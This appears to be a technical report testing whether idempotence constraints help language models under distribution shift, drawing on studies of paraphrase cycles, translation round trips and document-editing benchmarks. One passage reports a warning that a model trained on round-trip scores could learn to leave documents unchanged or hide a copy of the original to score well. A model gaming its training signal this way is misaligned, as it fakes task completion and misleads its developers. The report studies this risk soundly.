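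The larger difficulty for a test of idempotence is that most of these prompts have no single right answer. In a sample of English conversations from WildChat, 62% opened with a request for creative writing or similar help. A judge's preference between two stories doesn't test the hypothesis that answers become right more often. A tester could still take naturally shifted prompts from the LENS buckets by keeping only those with checkable answers, such as coding and arithmetic prompts. Coding and mathematics each made up between 6% and 7% of the sample.

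### New subjects and sources

Before LENS, most work on natural shift used tasks with known answers. Typically, researchers tune a model on one dataset and test it on another that poses the same task with different material. BOSS, a 2023 benchmark by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, does this for five tasks. In one, models are tuned on product reviews to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and one of the test sets consists of film reviews. Seegmiller and Preum cite BOSS among the evidence that language models fail to generalise across domains. They also cite GLUE-X, another 2023 benchmark, as showing that performance drops of 20% are frequent on shifted versions of standard language tasks.

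Yuan and colleagues chose datasets for BOSS that were clearly different from the tuning data and hard for the models, so its losses are larger than a typical change of subject would cause. They also tried five established methods for improving robustness, and none was significantly better overall than ordinary fine-tuning. An idempotence constraint would need to beat the same baseline.

A change of subject can involve more than covariate shift. Part of the drop in performance between two review datasets may come from concept shift, for example when "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Part may also come from differences in labelling, if one set of annotators called lukewarm reviews neutral and the other called them negative. Idempotence can't correct either of these, so a tester should check a sample of the errors before treating the whole drop as recoverable.

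### New languages

In *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*, Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe XTREME, a 2020 benchmark covering 40 languages from 12 families. Models performed significantly worse when moved from English to languages that pack more grammar into each word, such as Finnish or Turkish. Ni and colleagues argue that performance is still unequal across languages, and that benchmarks still treat language as little more than a label on the data.

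The choice of tuning data can easily cause a large shift in language. In ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared, 92% of turns are in English. In WildChat, 53% are in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. If a developer tunes a model on ShareGPT and releases it to users like WildChat's, nearly half of what those users write will be in languages that made up less than 8% of the tuning data. The pretraining corpus may have covered those languages well, which would reduce the loss in performance.

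For factual questions, a change of language is close to a pure covariate shift, because the capital of France doesn't depend on the language of the question. That makes it a good candidate for testing idempotence, as long as the measure of idempotence error doesn't count a switch of language between applications as a change of answer.

### Knowledge after the training cut-off

A model's training data stops at a cut-off date, and later events can change the correct answer to a question whose wording stays the same, such as "Who won the last World Cup?" This is called concept shift. Idempotence can't correct it, because a model that names the previous winner will probably name the same team when its answer is fed back.

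Other questions concern people or products that did not exist at the model's training cut-off. The model has no stored answer to these questions, so applying it repeatedly can at most show that its first answer was a guess.

The loss is more likely to be recoverable when the prompt supplies the new information. Seegmiller and Preum cite Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), who found that models' reading comprehension declines as passages drift in meaning from the versions in the pretraining data. These passages contain the necessary information, so better processing of the input could in principle recover the loss. An evaluation of idempotence that includes recent events should therefore report results separately for questions with and without supporting text, because the unrecoverable cases could otherwise hide a benefit in the others.

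### Specialists, general models and the frontier

A developer worried about shift can also prompt a general model instead of tuning a specialist. On BOSS, small models tuned for a task beat large ones on in-distribution data when they had enough training examples, but large models given a few worked examples in the prompt did better on the shifted test sets. A specialist seems to gain accuracy on familiar inputs partly by relying on features of its tuning data that don't hold elsewhere. That comparison dates from 2023, and general models have improved a lot since, so the specialists' advantage on familiar data may well have shrunk.

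LENS can't update the comparison, because both models in each test were tuned on a narrow group of users. Testing a general assistant on the same prompts, without further tuning, would have shown whether the mismatched model did worse because its data came from the wrong users or because tuning on any narrow group hurts performance.

LENS also does not show whether larger models lose less. Qwen2.5-14B had slightly higher loss rates than Qwen2.5-7B over time (45% against 44%) and between user groups (89% against 88%). But each model was compared with an oracle of its own size, so the larger model may have given better answers than the smaller one throughout and still lost just as often.

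There is little evidence on how these natural shifts affect frontier models. LENS uses GPT-4o only as a judge, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only as sources of replies to imitate. Outsiders also can't sort a frontier model's prompts into familiar and unfamiliar users or subjects, because its training data is undisclosed. They can sort prompts by time, since a prompt written after a model's release can't have been in its training data, although a very similar one may have been. A tester could score an older and a newer frontier model on prompts from before the older one's cut-off and from after its release. If the older model falls further behind on the later prompts, it's unlikely to be only because those prompts are harder, since both models were tested on the same ones.

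## Measuring what a language model does to its own output

An idempotence constraint can only help where a model changes its own output on a second application. Most evidence on how often ordinary models do this comes from researchers who were studying something else, such as the variety of machine-written paraphrases or the risk of letting an AI system edit documents. There are three main ways to measure it:

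- Repeating one instruction. The tester gives the model a text with an instruction such as "paraphrase this", then gives it the result with the same instruction, and so on. This measures the idempotence error directly.
- Making round trips. The tester asks for an edit, then for the edit that should undo it, and compares the result with the original. Because the original is the right answer, this also shows whether the changes did damage.
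- Returning a draft. The tester asks a question, then asks it again with the model's first answer attached. This suits questions with short answers.

### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds. In each round, the models saw only the latest version. The researchers measured the difference between two versions by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled so that 0 means identical and 1 means entirely different.

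Under repeated paraphrasing, the wording settled into a two-step cycle instead of moving further and further from the original. In one example, GPT-4o mini paraphrased a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate. Round 7 used "in this way" and "safeguard", round 8 used "in this manner" and "protection", and round 9 went back to "in this way" and "safeguard".

To measure the strength of the cycle, Wang and colleagues define a periodicity degree, τ. If Tᵢ is the text after round i, d is the edit distance and M is the number of rounds, then

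τ = 1 − [d(T₃, T₁) + d(T₄, T₂) + … + d(T_M, T_{M−2})] / (M − 2).

With 15 rounds, τ is 1 minus the average of 13 distances, each between a text and the one two rounds earlier. If the two texts in every pair are identical, τ is 1. Llama3-70B had a τ of 0.60, Mistral-7B 0.71, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, 0.86.

A high τ doesn't establish a two-step cycle by itself, because a model that returned its input unchanged would also have a τ of 1. The distance between consecutive versions must also be large. The study's grids of distances between all pairs of rounds show the two-step pattern, with even rounds resembling other even rounds and odd rounds resembling other odd rounds. When the researchers told GPT-4o mini to vary its grammar and syntax, versions two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase.

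Once the cycle has set in, f(f(x)) is near x and not near f(x). The cycle takes a few rounds to start when x is human writing. At first, when the model is asked to paraphrase its own version, it assigns low probability to the human original. The probability of returning to the previous version rises quickly in later rounds, when the model has written both versions.

### Why paraphrases cycle, and when a cycle is a fault

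A model instructed to paraphrase has to produce something different from its input. The version from one round earlier is different, has the same meaning and is already in wording that the model favours.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues gave the model both the current and previous versions and required the new paraphrase to differ from both. The two-step cycle became a three-step cycle, as expected if the model returns to the most recent version it is still allowed to use.

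Passing on the most probable of ten candidate paraphrases at each step also strengthened the cycle. Choosing a candidate at random instead lowered τ with little loss of meaning. Raising the temperature made the versions more varied but didn't remove the cycle before the text became nonsense. The cycle also persisted when the researchers switched among four models or among four prompts.

Idempotence, meaning f(f(x)) = f(x), is the wrong requirement for paraphrasing. To meet it, a model told to paraphrase its own paraphrase would have to ignore the instruction and return the text unchanged. Idempotence makes more sense for tasks such as correcting spelling, where a correct text needs no further changes.

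Wang and colleagues also tested polishing and clarifying a text, which are closer to such tasks. τ was 0.86 for polishing, 0.83 for clarifying, 0.80 for paraphrasing, 0.65 for turning informal text into formal text, and 0.87 for translating back and forth. A high τ for polishing could mean that the model alternates between two versions or that it has almost stopped making changes. Only in the second case is the model nearly idempotent, so a tester also needs to measure the distance between consecutive versions.

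The study offers some encouragement for an idempotence constraint, because the cycle absorbs small disturbances. When the researchers replaced 5% of the text with synonyms after each round, τ fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. Swapping words had a larger effect, lowering it to 0.62. Repeated application might lead a clean input and a noisy one to the same answer by erasing their superficial differences, but τ can't show this because it compares versions within a single chain. A direct test would start one chain from a clean text and another from a misspelt copy, then measure whether they converge. It would also need to check that they converge on something correct, since the wording the model settles on may not preserve the facts.

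### A hundred translations there and back

A round trip g translates a text into another language and back. If the translator were perfect, g would preserve the text's meaning, so applying g any number of times would leave the facts intact.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran 100 such trips on each of 450 short English documents from collections of books, film scripts and BBC news. They used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and six other languages. They measured factual accuracy by having another model split each returned text into separate claims and check them against the original.

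In one chain through Thai, the original news item reports that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth trip, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the fiftieth, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation, and by the hundredth, the compensation had gone to a small car.

Some of these errors are more stable than others. The model had changed pounds to dollars by the tenth trip, and they were still dollars at the hundredth, but the vehicle kept changing. A measure of idempotence error would register the changes of vehicle, but would miss the wrong currency once the currency stopped changing.

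Translation through French preserved facts much better than translation through Thai. On the news items, the accuracy score's average slope for Llama was −0.004 through French and −0.018 through Thai. For Mistral, the slopes were −0.007 and −0.038. These figures are reliable only for comparing languages and models. If the score runs from 0 to 1, it can't fall by 0.038 on each of 100 trips, so the slopes can't be average losses per trip.

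The difference between languages bears on the first link in the hypothesis, that shifted inputs raise the idempotence error. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the extra distortion partly to how rare a language is in the training data and partly to how unlike English it is, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Differences in script can't be the whole explanation either, because on the news items Mistral lost slightly more through Vietnamese, which uses the Latin alphabet, than through Chinese (−0.027 against −0.024).

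These results are compatible with the τ of 0.87 that Wang and colleagues found for translation, which means that texts in the same language still differed by 0.13 on average after each round trip. If these small changes accumulate, the text can end up far from the original even though the model is close to a fixed point on every trip. Mohamed and colleagues reduced the distortion by controlling the temperature and using a more restrictive prompt, but neither prevented it.

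### Round trips through working documents

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests round trips with many kinds of edit besides translation. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, from accounting and crystallography to recipes and music notation. Each of its 310 test environments has a real document and five to ten possible edits, each paired with an instruction that should undo it. For example, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order.

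A full test has ten round trips, or 20 interactions with the model. Each interaction is a fresh session that contains the current files, some irrelevant documents and one instruction. A program then parses the final document and compares its contents with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Reordering the ingredient list does not lower the score.

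Laban and colleagues tested 19 models, which lost about 50% of the content on average. Three frontier models lost about 25% on average, with final scores of 71.5% for GPT-5.4, 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest model, lost 90%.

Python code was the main exception. Seventeen of the 19 models kept at least 98% of it, the threshold Laban and colleagues set for trusting a model with such work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that threshold in 11 of the 52 fields, and most other models reached it in fewer. Models also did well on repetitive, highly structured documents such as chess records, and worse on text with a rich vocabulary. Python is abundant in training data, so the Python result could be another sign that models preserve familiar material better. The reason may instead be that Python is highly structured, or that developers can check code automatically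 during training.

The frontier results also depend on document length and on whether irrelevant documents are present. GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9% of documents of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant documents raised its score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

### From round trips to idempotence error

The headline figures don't measure idempotence, because the edits vary from one round trip to the next. Suppose one round trip always deletes a document's comments, another always deletes its dates, and neither changes anything else. Each is idempotent, since repeating it deletes nothing more. But in a test that applies one after the other, the document loses its comments and then its dates, which looks like continuing decay.

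A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring idempotence. Laban and colleagues took one environment from each of 50 fields, had four OpenAI models repeat the same round trip ten times, and compared the results with those from the usual mixture of edits.

| Model | One trip (%) | Two trips, same edit (%) | Ten trips, same edit (%) | Ten trips, varied edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
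| GPT-5.4 | 94.0 | 92.1 | 87.1 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.5 | 89.7 | 84.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.4 | 85.6 | 77.4 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.1 | 84.8 | 73.9 | 51.4 |

(The paper's text gives 88.5% for GPT-5.4 after ten trips with the same edit, which its own table gives as the figure after eight.)

Most of the loss in the usual test therefore comes from varying the edits. When a single edit was repeated, GPT-5.4 lost 6 points on the first round trip and about 0.8 points on each of the next nine. Its round trip is much closer to idempotent than the headline figure suggests, but repeating it still does some new damage.

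These scores also bound the idempotence error. Let d(s, g(s)) be the loss after one trip on document s, and d(s, g(g(s))) the loss after two. For GPT-5.4 they average 6.0 and 7.9 points. If the loss behaves like an ordinary distance, then by the triangle inequality the distance between g(s) and g(g(s)) is at least the difference between the two losses and at most their sum. GPT-5.4's average idempotence error is therefore between 1.9 and 13.9 points. The range is wide because two damaged documents can have the same score but different errors. Comparing each version with the previous one, as well as with the original, would remove the uncertainty.

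The damage continues when the edits are repeated for longer. No environment has more than ten edits, so in tests with 50 round trips, every trip after the tenth reuses an earlier edit. GPT-5.4's score fell from about 73% after ten trips to about 59% after 50, though the losses slowed down.

A model's losses can slow because it has little content left to damage. Between the eighth and tenth trips of the main test, GPT-5 Nano lost only 0.3 points while GPT-5.4 lost 1.6, but GPT-5 Nano had already destroyed about 90% of the content. A tester who looked only at the change in score between trips would conclude that the worst model was the most stable.

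### Rare failures and unreliable distances

Most of the damage in DELEGATE-52 comes from a few large failures. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no critical failures in 62% of its runs, but these failures accounted for 86% of its total loss. For the other models, the share was 81% to 97%.

Idempotence error may well be just as uneven, near zero for most documents and very large for a few. Measuring it would then require many documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure on 6.5% of its first trips, so a test on 50 documents would contain about three such failures. If a constraint were trained on a small sample of outputs, that sample would likewise include few of the errors that matter most.

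Large failures can also persist as stable errors in later sessions. If a model drops an ingredient from a recipe, nothing in the next session shows that the ingredient was ever there. Weaker models mostly deleted content. Deletions accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for Anthropic's Claude models, which mostly altered content. Alterations are harder to notice because the document stays the same length.

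The choice of measure for the distance between two texts also matters. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g edits one character and ruins the recipe, while changing it to 0.2 kg is a larger edit that makes no difference. Laban and colleagues compared several general-purpose measures with their specialised scores. On documents whose length had changed by no more than about 20%, GPT-5.4 acting as a judge matched those scores best, with a rank correlation of only 0.47. Measures based on shared characters or word sequences had correlations of about 0.4. Idempotence error computed with one of these measures may therefore reflect mostly style.

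### Doing nothing, and doing the work with tools

A model that returned the document unchanged after both instructions would get a perfect round-trip score. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. It labeled 94% of them as full or partial attempts, so the scores mostly reflect real editing. But about 17% of the steps were only partial, and a partial edit is usually easier to undo, so the reported scores may be slightly too high.

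The loophole in round-trip scores would matter more if developers trained models on them. Laban and colleagues warn that a model could learn to leave the document unchanged, or to hide a copy of the original in the edited file. They suggest rewarding the model for following the instruction as well as for preserving the content.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published after the paper attracted attention, explains that DELEGATE-52 is a stress test with little human checking between steps and doesn't measure whether users got what they wanted. The notes report a loss of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models over 20 interactions, and less than 1% on average for Python.

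Microsoft also argues that production systems can reduce the damage with checking procedures and specialised tools, though it gives no measurements of such systems. In the paper, basic tools for reading and writing files and running code didn't help. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% with the tools and 71.5% without them. A better design might help, for example by comparing the document before and after each edit. A tester should therefore state whether f is the model alone or the model with its tools, because the two can have different idempotence errors.

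The newest OpenAI model in these tests, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026. GPT-4o, from November 2024, had a final score of 14.7%, so OpenAI's models improved by almost 57 points in 16 months. The figures above describe models available in early 2026, and models released since then probably lose less.

### Returning an answer with its question

The model answers a question x with y₁, then computes a second answer y₂ from x and y₁ together. The first answer is stable if y₂ means the same as y₁.

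When the right answers are known, two rates show whether the second look helps. The abandonment rate, b, is the share of right answers that the model replaces with wrong ones. The repair rate, r, is the share of wrong answers that it replaces with right ones. If the first answers have accuracy a, the second look changes accuracy by

(1 − a)r − ab.

Suppose that a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, then changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 20% of its wrong ones. It loses four right answers and gains four, so its accuracy stays at 80% although at least eight answers changed. To improve its accuracy, it would have to correct wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones. At an accuracy of 95%, it would have to correct them at more than 19 times that rate, because there are so few errors.

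Some of the remaining wrong answers are stable errors, which the model leaves unchanged. It replaces the others with different wrong answers. Of these two kinds, only the replacements add to the idempotence error.

The tester also needs a control in which the model answers the question again without seeing its draft. Suppose it repeats a wrong answer 60% of the time without the draft and 85% of the time with it. Seeing the draft then accounts for 25 of the 85 percentage points. The wording of the second request can also affect the result. "Find the mistake in this answer" implies that there is one, so it is a request for a change, like an instruction to paraphrase.

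There is evidence that models rely too heavily on what is already in the conversation. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations from WildChat and another collection and had four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, write the next reply. They gave the models either the whole conversation or a version with the earlier replies removed, with each earlier reply cut to a one-sentence summary, or with only the latest exchange kept. GPT-5 compared the resulting replies without being told which version each came from.

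The one-sentence summaries often led to better replies than the full text. When given the full text, models sometimes repeated their earlier answers instead of answering the new request. They also carried errors forward. In one example, a user asked for code that grouped data using a method called UMAP, and later asked for another method, t-SNE. The model copied a setting from the UMAP code into the new code, where it caused a bug. Without the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code.

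Huang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 15 models received school arithmetic problems one piece at a time. The models were substantially less accurate than when they received the whole problem at once. The researchers attributed this mainly to models guessing the missing details and attempting a solution too early.

These results make it plausible that a model shown its own wrong answer will often keep it, but the evidence is indirect. The user asks for something new at each turn, whereas an idempotence test repeats the same question. In the main comparison by Huang and colleagues, the earlier replies also came from the chat logs, not from the model being tested. A separate run did use each model's own replies, and leaving them out often made little difference to quality. But a preference between two replies doesn't measure how many wrong answers a model kept or how many right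 ones it gave up. Anyone planning to apply an idempotence constraint to question answering should first measure those two rates on the unconstrained model.

### Retraining on a model's own output

Developers can also repeatedly train a model on its own output. Mohamed and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained this way gradually lost the rarer parts of the original data, an effect called model collapse. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) uses "idempotent" for this repeated training, where each round updates the model's weights. In f(f(x)) = f(x), the weights stay fixed and only the text changes. The two properties are independent. A further round of training could leave a model unchanged, and that model could still change its own paragraph every time the paragraph was fed back in.

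## Stating the constraint for text, and what it can guarantee

A claim that a language model is idempotent is incomplete without a map and a distance. The map determines what the model receives on the second application, and the distance determines which differences between the two outputs count. Whether a low idempotence error is desirable also depends on these choices, because on some tasks a perfect model would have a high one.

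### Which map should be idempotent

The simpler choice is the map f from text to text under a fixed instruction, such as "correct the spelling". This choice makes sense for tasks where a perfect model would be idempotent. Spelling correction is one such task, and normalising is another, since a date already written as 2026-10-07 needs no further change. *Enforcing Idempotency in Neural Networks* (Jensen and Vicary, 2025) gives sorting, denoising, data compression and image generation as further examples.

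A perfect model would violate the constraint on other tasks, such as paraphrasing, or continuation, which adds new text every time. Translation is a less obvious case. A model told to translate into French could satisfy the constraint by copying any French text it is given, so its second output doesn't show whether the first was a good translation. Small differences in the instruction can also matter. Repeating "cut this text to half its length" should shorten the text each time, while repeating "cut this text to at most 100 words" should change nothing after the first time.

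For question answering, the map has to be g(x, y), which takes a question x and a draft answer y. Durasov and colleagues use this form for their networks, which have an extra input that holds either an answer or, when there is no answer yet, a neutral signal written 0. The first answer is y₀ = g(x, 0), the second is y₁ = g(x, y₀), and the idempotence error is the distance between them. In a language model, the extra input can be a line of the prompt that reads "Draft answer: none" the first time. Using the same template both times ensures that only the draft changes.

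The tester also has to decide how much of the output counts as y. A model given its whole written solution has more to copy than one given only the final number.

Stability of y₀ is a weaker condition than idempotence of g(x, ·), which requires g(x, g(x, y)) = g(x, y) for every possible draft y. Suppose a model answers 56 when asked for 7 × 8 and returns 56 unchanged when given it as a draft, but changes a draft of 54 to 55 and a draft of 55 to 56. Its own answer is stable, although g(x, ·) isn't idempotent. The weaker condition is usually the relevant one, because in use the model only receives its own drafts.

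### Measuring the distance between two answers

For networks whose outputs are lists of numbers, Jensen and Vicary use the squared difference between the first and second outputs. Text needs a different measure. Suppose a model's first answer is "The mushroom is edible". The answer "You can eat this mushroom" means the same thing in different words, while "The mushroom is inedible" adds only two letters but means the opposite.

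| Distance | What counts as a change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Any different character | Treats a reworded answer as a new one |
| Edit distance | The number of characters changed | "Edible" and "inedible" are close |
| Embedding distance | A difference between vectors that represent content | Opposite claims on one subject can have similar vectors |
| Mutual entailment | Either answer fails to follow from the other | Relies on another model's judgement |
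| Same final answer | A different extracted answer | Ignores the rest of the output |
| Divergence between output distributions | A shift in the probabilities of answers | Needs the probabilities, and in long answers mixes wording with content |

Exact match suits spelling correction, because a corrector should leave correct text unchanged. For questions with short answers, comparing the final answers is usually best, since the accuracy score relies on the same comparison. For longer answers, mutual entailment probably comes closest to testing whether two answers mean the same thing. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) uses it to decide whether a model has repeated an answer.

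Two final answers can also agree by chance. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, correct for this by replacing the observed agreement rate C with (C − p)/(1 − p), where p is the rate expected by chance. With four options and p = 0.25, an agreement rate of 70% becomes 0.6. But setting p = 0.25 assumes that guesses are spread evenly across the options, so a model that always chooses option A still gets a perfect score.

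For short answers, a simple divergence is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and that of "no" rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the distance is 0.1. Exact match would not detect this change, because "yes" is still the more probable answer.

### When the output is a random draw

If the model samples its output, let K(z|y) be the probability that it produces the text z when given the text y. The probability of getting from x to z in two applications is the sum of K(y|x) K(z|y) over every possible intermediate text y. If K is written as a matrix, this sum is an entry of K². The model is idempotent if K² = K, meaning that two applications give the same distribution of outputs as one.

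Individual outputs can keep changing even when K² = K, as they do for the model that answers "yes" with probability 0.7 whatever its input. *Absolute continuity, supports and idempotent splitting in categorical probability* (Fritz, Gonda and colleagues, 2023) calls an idempotent map static if it also returns each of its own outputs unchanged. A corrected document is guaranteed to stay the same when K is applied again only if K is static.

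David Blackwell proved that the outputs of any map with K² = K fall into separate classes, and that applying the map to any member of a class gives the same distribution over that class. In a language model, a class could contain all the phrasings of one answer, so the model would settle on an answer and then keep rewording it at random. Fritz and colleagues prove a stronger result, that any such map can be split into choosing a class and then drawing a member of it, but neither theorem guarantees that the chosen class is the right answer.

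Paraphrasing can also satisfy K² = K if the model samples at random. Suppose a sentence has n phrasings and the model picks one uniformly. The equation holds if the model may pick the phrasing it was given. If it must pick a different one, one application never returns the original, but two return it with probability 1/(n − 1). That gives an exact two-step cycle with two phrasings, but a probability of only 1% with 101. The strong cycles that Wang and colleagues measured therefore fit models that choose among only a few favoured phrasings.

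To test K² = K on one input, a tester could run the model 200 times, feed each output back once, and compare how often each answer occurs in the first 200 outputs and the second 200.

### Projections, and what the analogy leaves out

In linear algebra, a matrix A is idempotent, or a projection, if A² = A. If A multiplies some vector by λ, applying A twice multiplies that vector by λ². Since A² = A, λ² = λ, so every eigenvalue λ is 0 or 1. A projection therefore keeps some directions and erases others. For example, the matrix that sends (a, b) to (a, 0) erases the second coordinate. Idempotence might help under distribution shift in a similar way. If typos affected only the erased directions, a clean question and a misspelt copy would give the same output.

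A matrix A with A² = A moves every point to the nearest point it leaves unchanged only if A is also symmetric, which makes it an orthogonal projection. For example, the matrix that sends (a, b) to (a + b, 0) satisfies A² = A but isn't symmetric. It sends (1, 2) to (3, 0), although (1, 0) is the nearest point that it leaves unchanged. Durasov and colleagues equate idempotence in linear operators with orthogonal projection, but this holds only for symmetric ones. So the analogy doesn't support the common reading that the model moves a strange input to the nearest valid one. A spelling corrector, for instance, can change "actualy" to "annually" and then leave "annually" alone.

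Language models aren't linear, so this is only an analogy. An idempotent model moves its input to one of its own fixed points, and Durasov and colleagues interpret these points as the set of valid pairs of inputs and answers. Training can make this interpretation roughly true on the training data, but a tester still needs to find out whether it remains true on shifted data.

### Maps that pass without doing the task

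The identity map and constant maps are both idempotent. As a spelling corrector, the identity map would leave every mistake in place, and a constant map would replace every document with the same text.

Giving the model a draft answer along with the question allows two more trivial solutions. The model can copy any draft it receives, or ignore the draft and answer the question from scratch. With greedy decoding, both solutions have zero idempotence error on every question, including those the model gets wrong.

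Copying is a particular risk because of how the networks are trained. Durasov and colleagues train theirs to give the right answer both when the draft input is neutral and when it already contains the right answer. A network could do both by solving the question when there is no draft and copying the draft otherwise. It would then have zero idempotence error on any input, however shifted. Their networks evidently didn't learn this, since their idempotence error rose on unfamiliar inputs. A language model might, because it can already copy text from its prompt. Durasov and colleagues also warn that updates at test time could push g(x, ·) towards the identity, which would mean copying the draft.

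An ideal model would return the right answer whatever draft it received, so g(x, ·) would be constant for any one question. Ignoring the draft is therefore not a fault in itself, but it makes the idempotence error uninformative, because the error is zero whether the answer is right or wrong.

A tester can detect both cases by supplying drafts that the model didn't write. A model that copies will return a planted wrong answer, and one that ignores drafts will give its usual answer every time.

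### A bound on the error

Ruling out the trivial maps does not settle how far a stable answer can be from the right one. The bound below is original to this report. It uses only the triangle inequality and applies to answers with a well-defined distance between them, such as numbers.

Let y* be the right answer to a question x and y₀ the model's first answer. The bound depends on three quantities:

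- d = ‖g(x, y₀) − y₀‖ is the idempotence error.
- ε = ‖g(x, y*) − y*‖ is how far the model moves the right answer when it receives it as a draft.
- L limits the influence of the draft. Changing the draft by some amount changes the output by at most L times that amount, and L is less than 1.

Going from y₀ to y* by way of g(x, y₀) and g(x, y*) gives

‖y₀ − y*‖ ≤ ‖y₀ − g(x, y₀)‖ + ‖g(x, y₀) − g(x, y*)‖ + ‖g(x, y*) − y*‖ ≤ d + L‖y₀ − y*‖ + ε.

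Subtracting L‖y₀ − y*‖ from both ends and dividing by 1 − L gives

‖y₀ − y*‖ ≤ (d + ε)/(1 − L).

Take L = 0.5 and d = 0.1. If ε = 0, the first answer is within 0.2 of the right one. If ε = 1, the bound is 2.2, although the idempotence error is the same.

A map with L < 1 has exactly one fixed point. The first answer is within d/(1 − L) of that fixed point, and the fixed point is within ε/(1 − L) of the right answer. Lowering d by changing the first answer brings it closer to the fixed point, even if the fixed point is not the right answer.

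For example, let g(x, y) = 0.5y + 0.5c(x), where c(x) = y* + 2. This model moves any draft halfway towards c(x). If its first answer is c(x), it returns c(x) again, so the answer is stable (d = 0) but wrong by 2. Given the right answer y* as a draft, the model returns y* + 1, so ε = 1 and the bound is 2. No smaller bound could hold for every model with these values of d, ε and L.

The same model can also make a right answer worse. If the first answer is y*, the model moves it to y* + 1, so d = 1. If an algorithm then lowers the idempotence error by adjusting the first answer, while the map used for the second application stays fixed, the error reaches zero only when the answer has moved to y* + 2.

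### The same bound for a yes-or-no question

The condition L < 1 is too strict for text when distance is measured by exact match or by edit distance in characters. Changing one character of the draft would have to change the output by less than one character, so the output couldn't change at all. Any draft can be turned into any other one character at a time, so only a model that gives the same output for every draft meets the condition.

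The bound becomes more useful with probabilities. Take a yes-or-no question whose right answer is "yes". Let b and r be the abandonment and repair rates for this one question, which are the probabilities that the model changes a draft of "yes" to "no" and a draft of "no" to "yes". Using the total variation distance, ‖y₀ − y*‖ is the probability that the first answer is wrong, d is the change in the probability of "yes" between the first and second answers, ε is b, and L is |1 − b − r|. If b + r is above 0 and at most 1, the bound becomes

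P(first answer wrong) ≤ (d + b)/(b + r).

With b = 0.05, r = 0.2 and d = 0, the bound is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. It is exact in this case, because the probabilities stay the same from one application to the next only if the model answers "yes" 80% of the time.

Now suppose the model behaves the same way, but the right answer is "no". It abandons a right draft with probability 0.2 and repairs a wrong one with probability 0.05, so it is wrong 80% of the time. The idempotence error is still zero, and someone without the answer key would see no difference between the two cases.

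If the model copies every draft unchanged, b and r are both zero, L is 1, and the bound guarantees nothing.

### Why stability can mislead on unfamiliar questions

Training can keep ε small on familiar data. Durasov and colleagues reduce ε directly by training a network to return the right answer when it receives that answer as a draft. If ε = 0, the idempotence error d is a good guide to the real error, which must lie between d/(1 + L) and d/(1 − L). With L = 0.5, the range is from about 0.67d to 2d.

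Distribution shift may raise ε, and measuring ε requires the right answer. The idempotence error won't always reveal the increase, because a model with a firm misconception can give the same wrong answer twice, even on a question unlike any it has seen. Durasov and colleagues argue that the error will reveal it. They reason that the first answer to an unfamiliar input is probably wrong, so the question and that answer form a pair unlike any in training, and the second answer will be unpredictable and very different from the first.

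Tan and colleagues found many errors of this kind in ordinary language models. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with greedy decoding, sampled 15 more answers to each at temperature 0.5, and called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

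These were repeated answers to the same question, not answers fed back into the model. But a model that gives the same wrong answer 16 times without seeing a draft will probably repeat it when shown a draft that contains it. If so, many of these errors are also stable errors.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether variation among samples could identify wrong answers. For inconsistent errors, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one 82% to 92% of the time. For self-consistent errors, the figure was 36% to 54%, about what guessing would achieve. Much of this drop follows from the definition, since an error counted as self-consistent only if its samples didn't vary. A classifier trained on the model's own activations provides a more informative comparison. It also did worse on self-consistent errors (75% to 86%) than on inconsistent ones (86%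 to 96%).

Adding activations from a different model improved detection. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. A second model may therefore supply some of the missing information about ε when nobody has the right answers.

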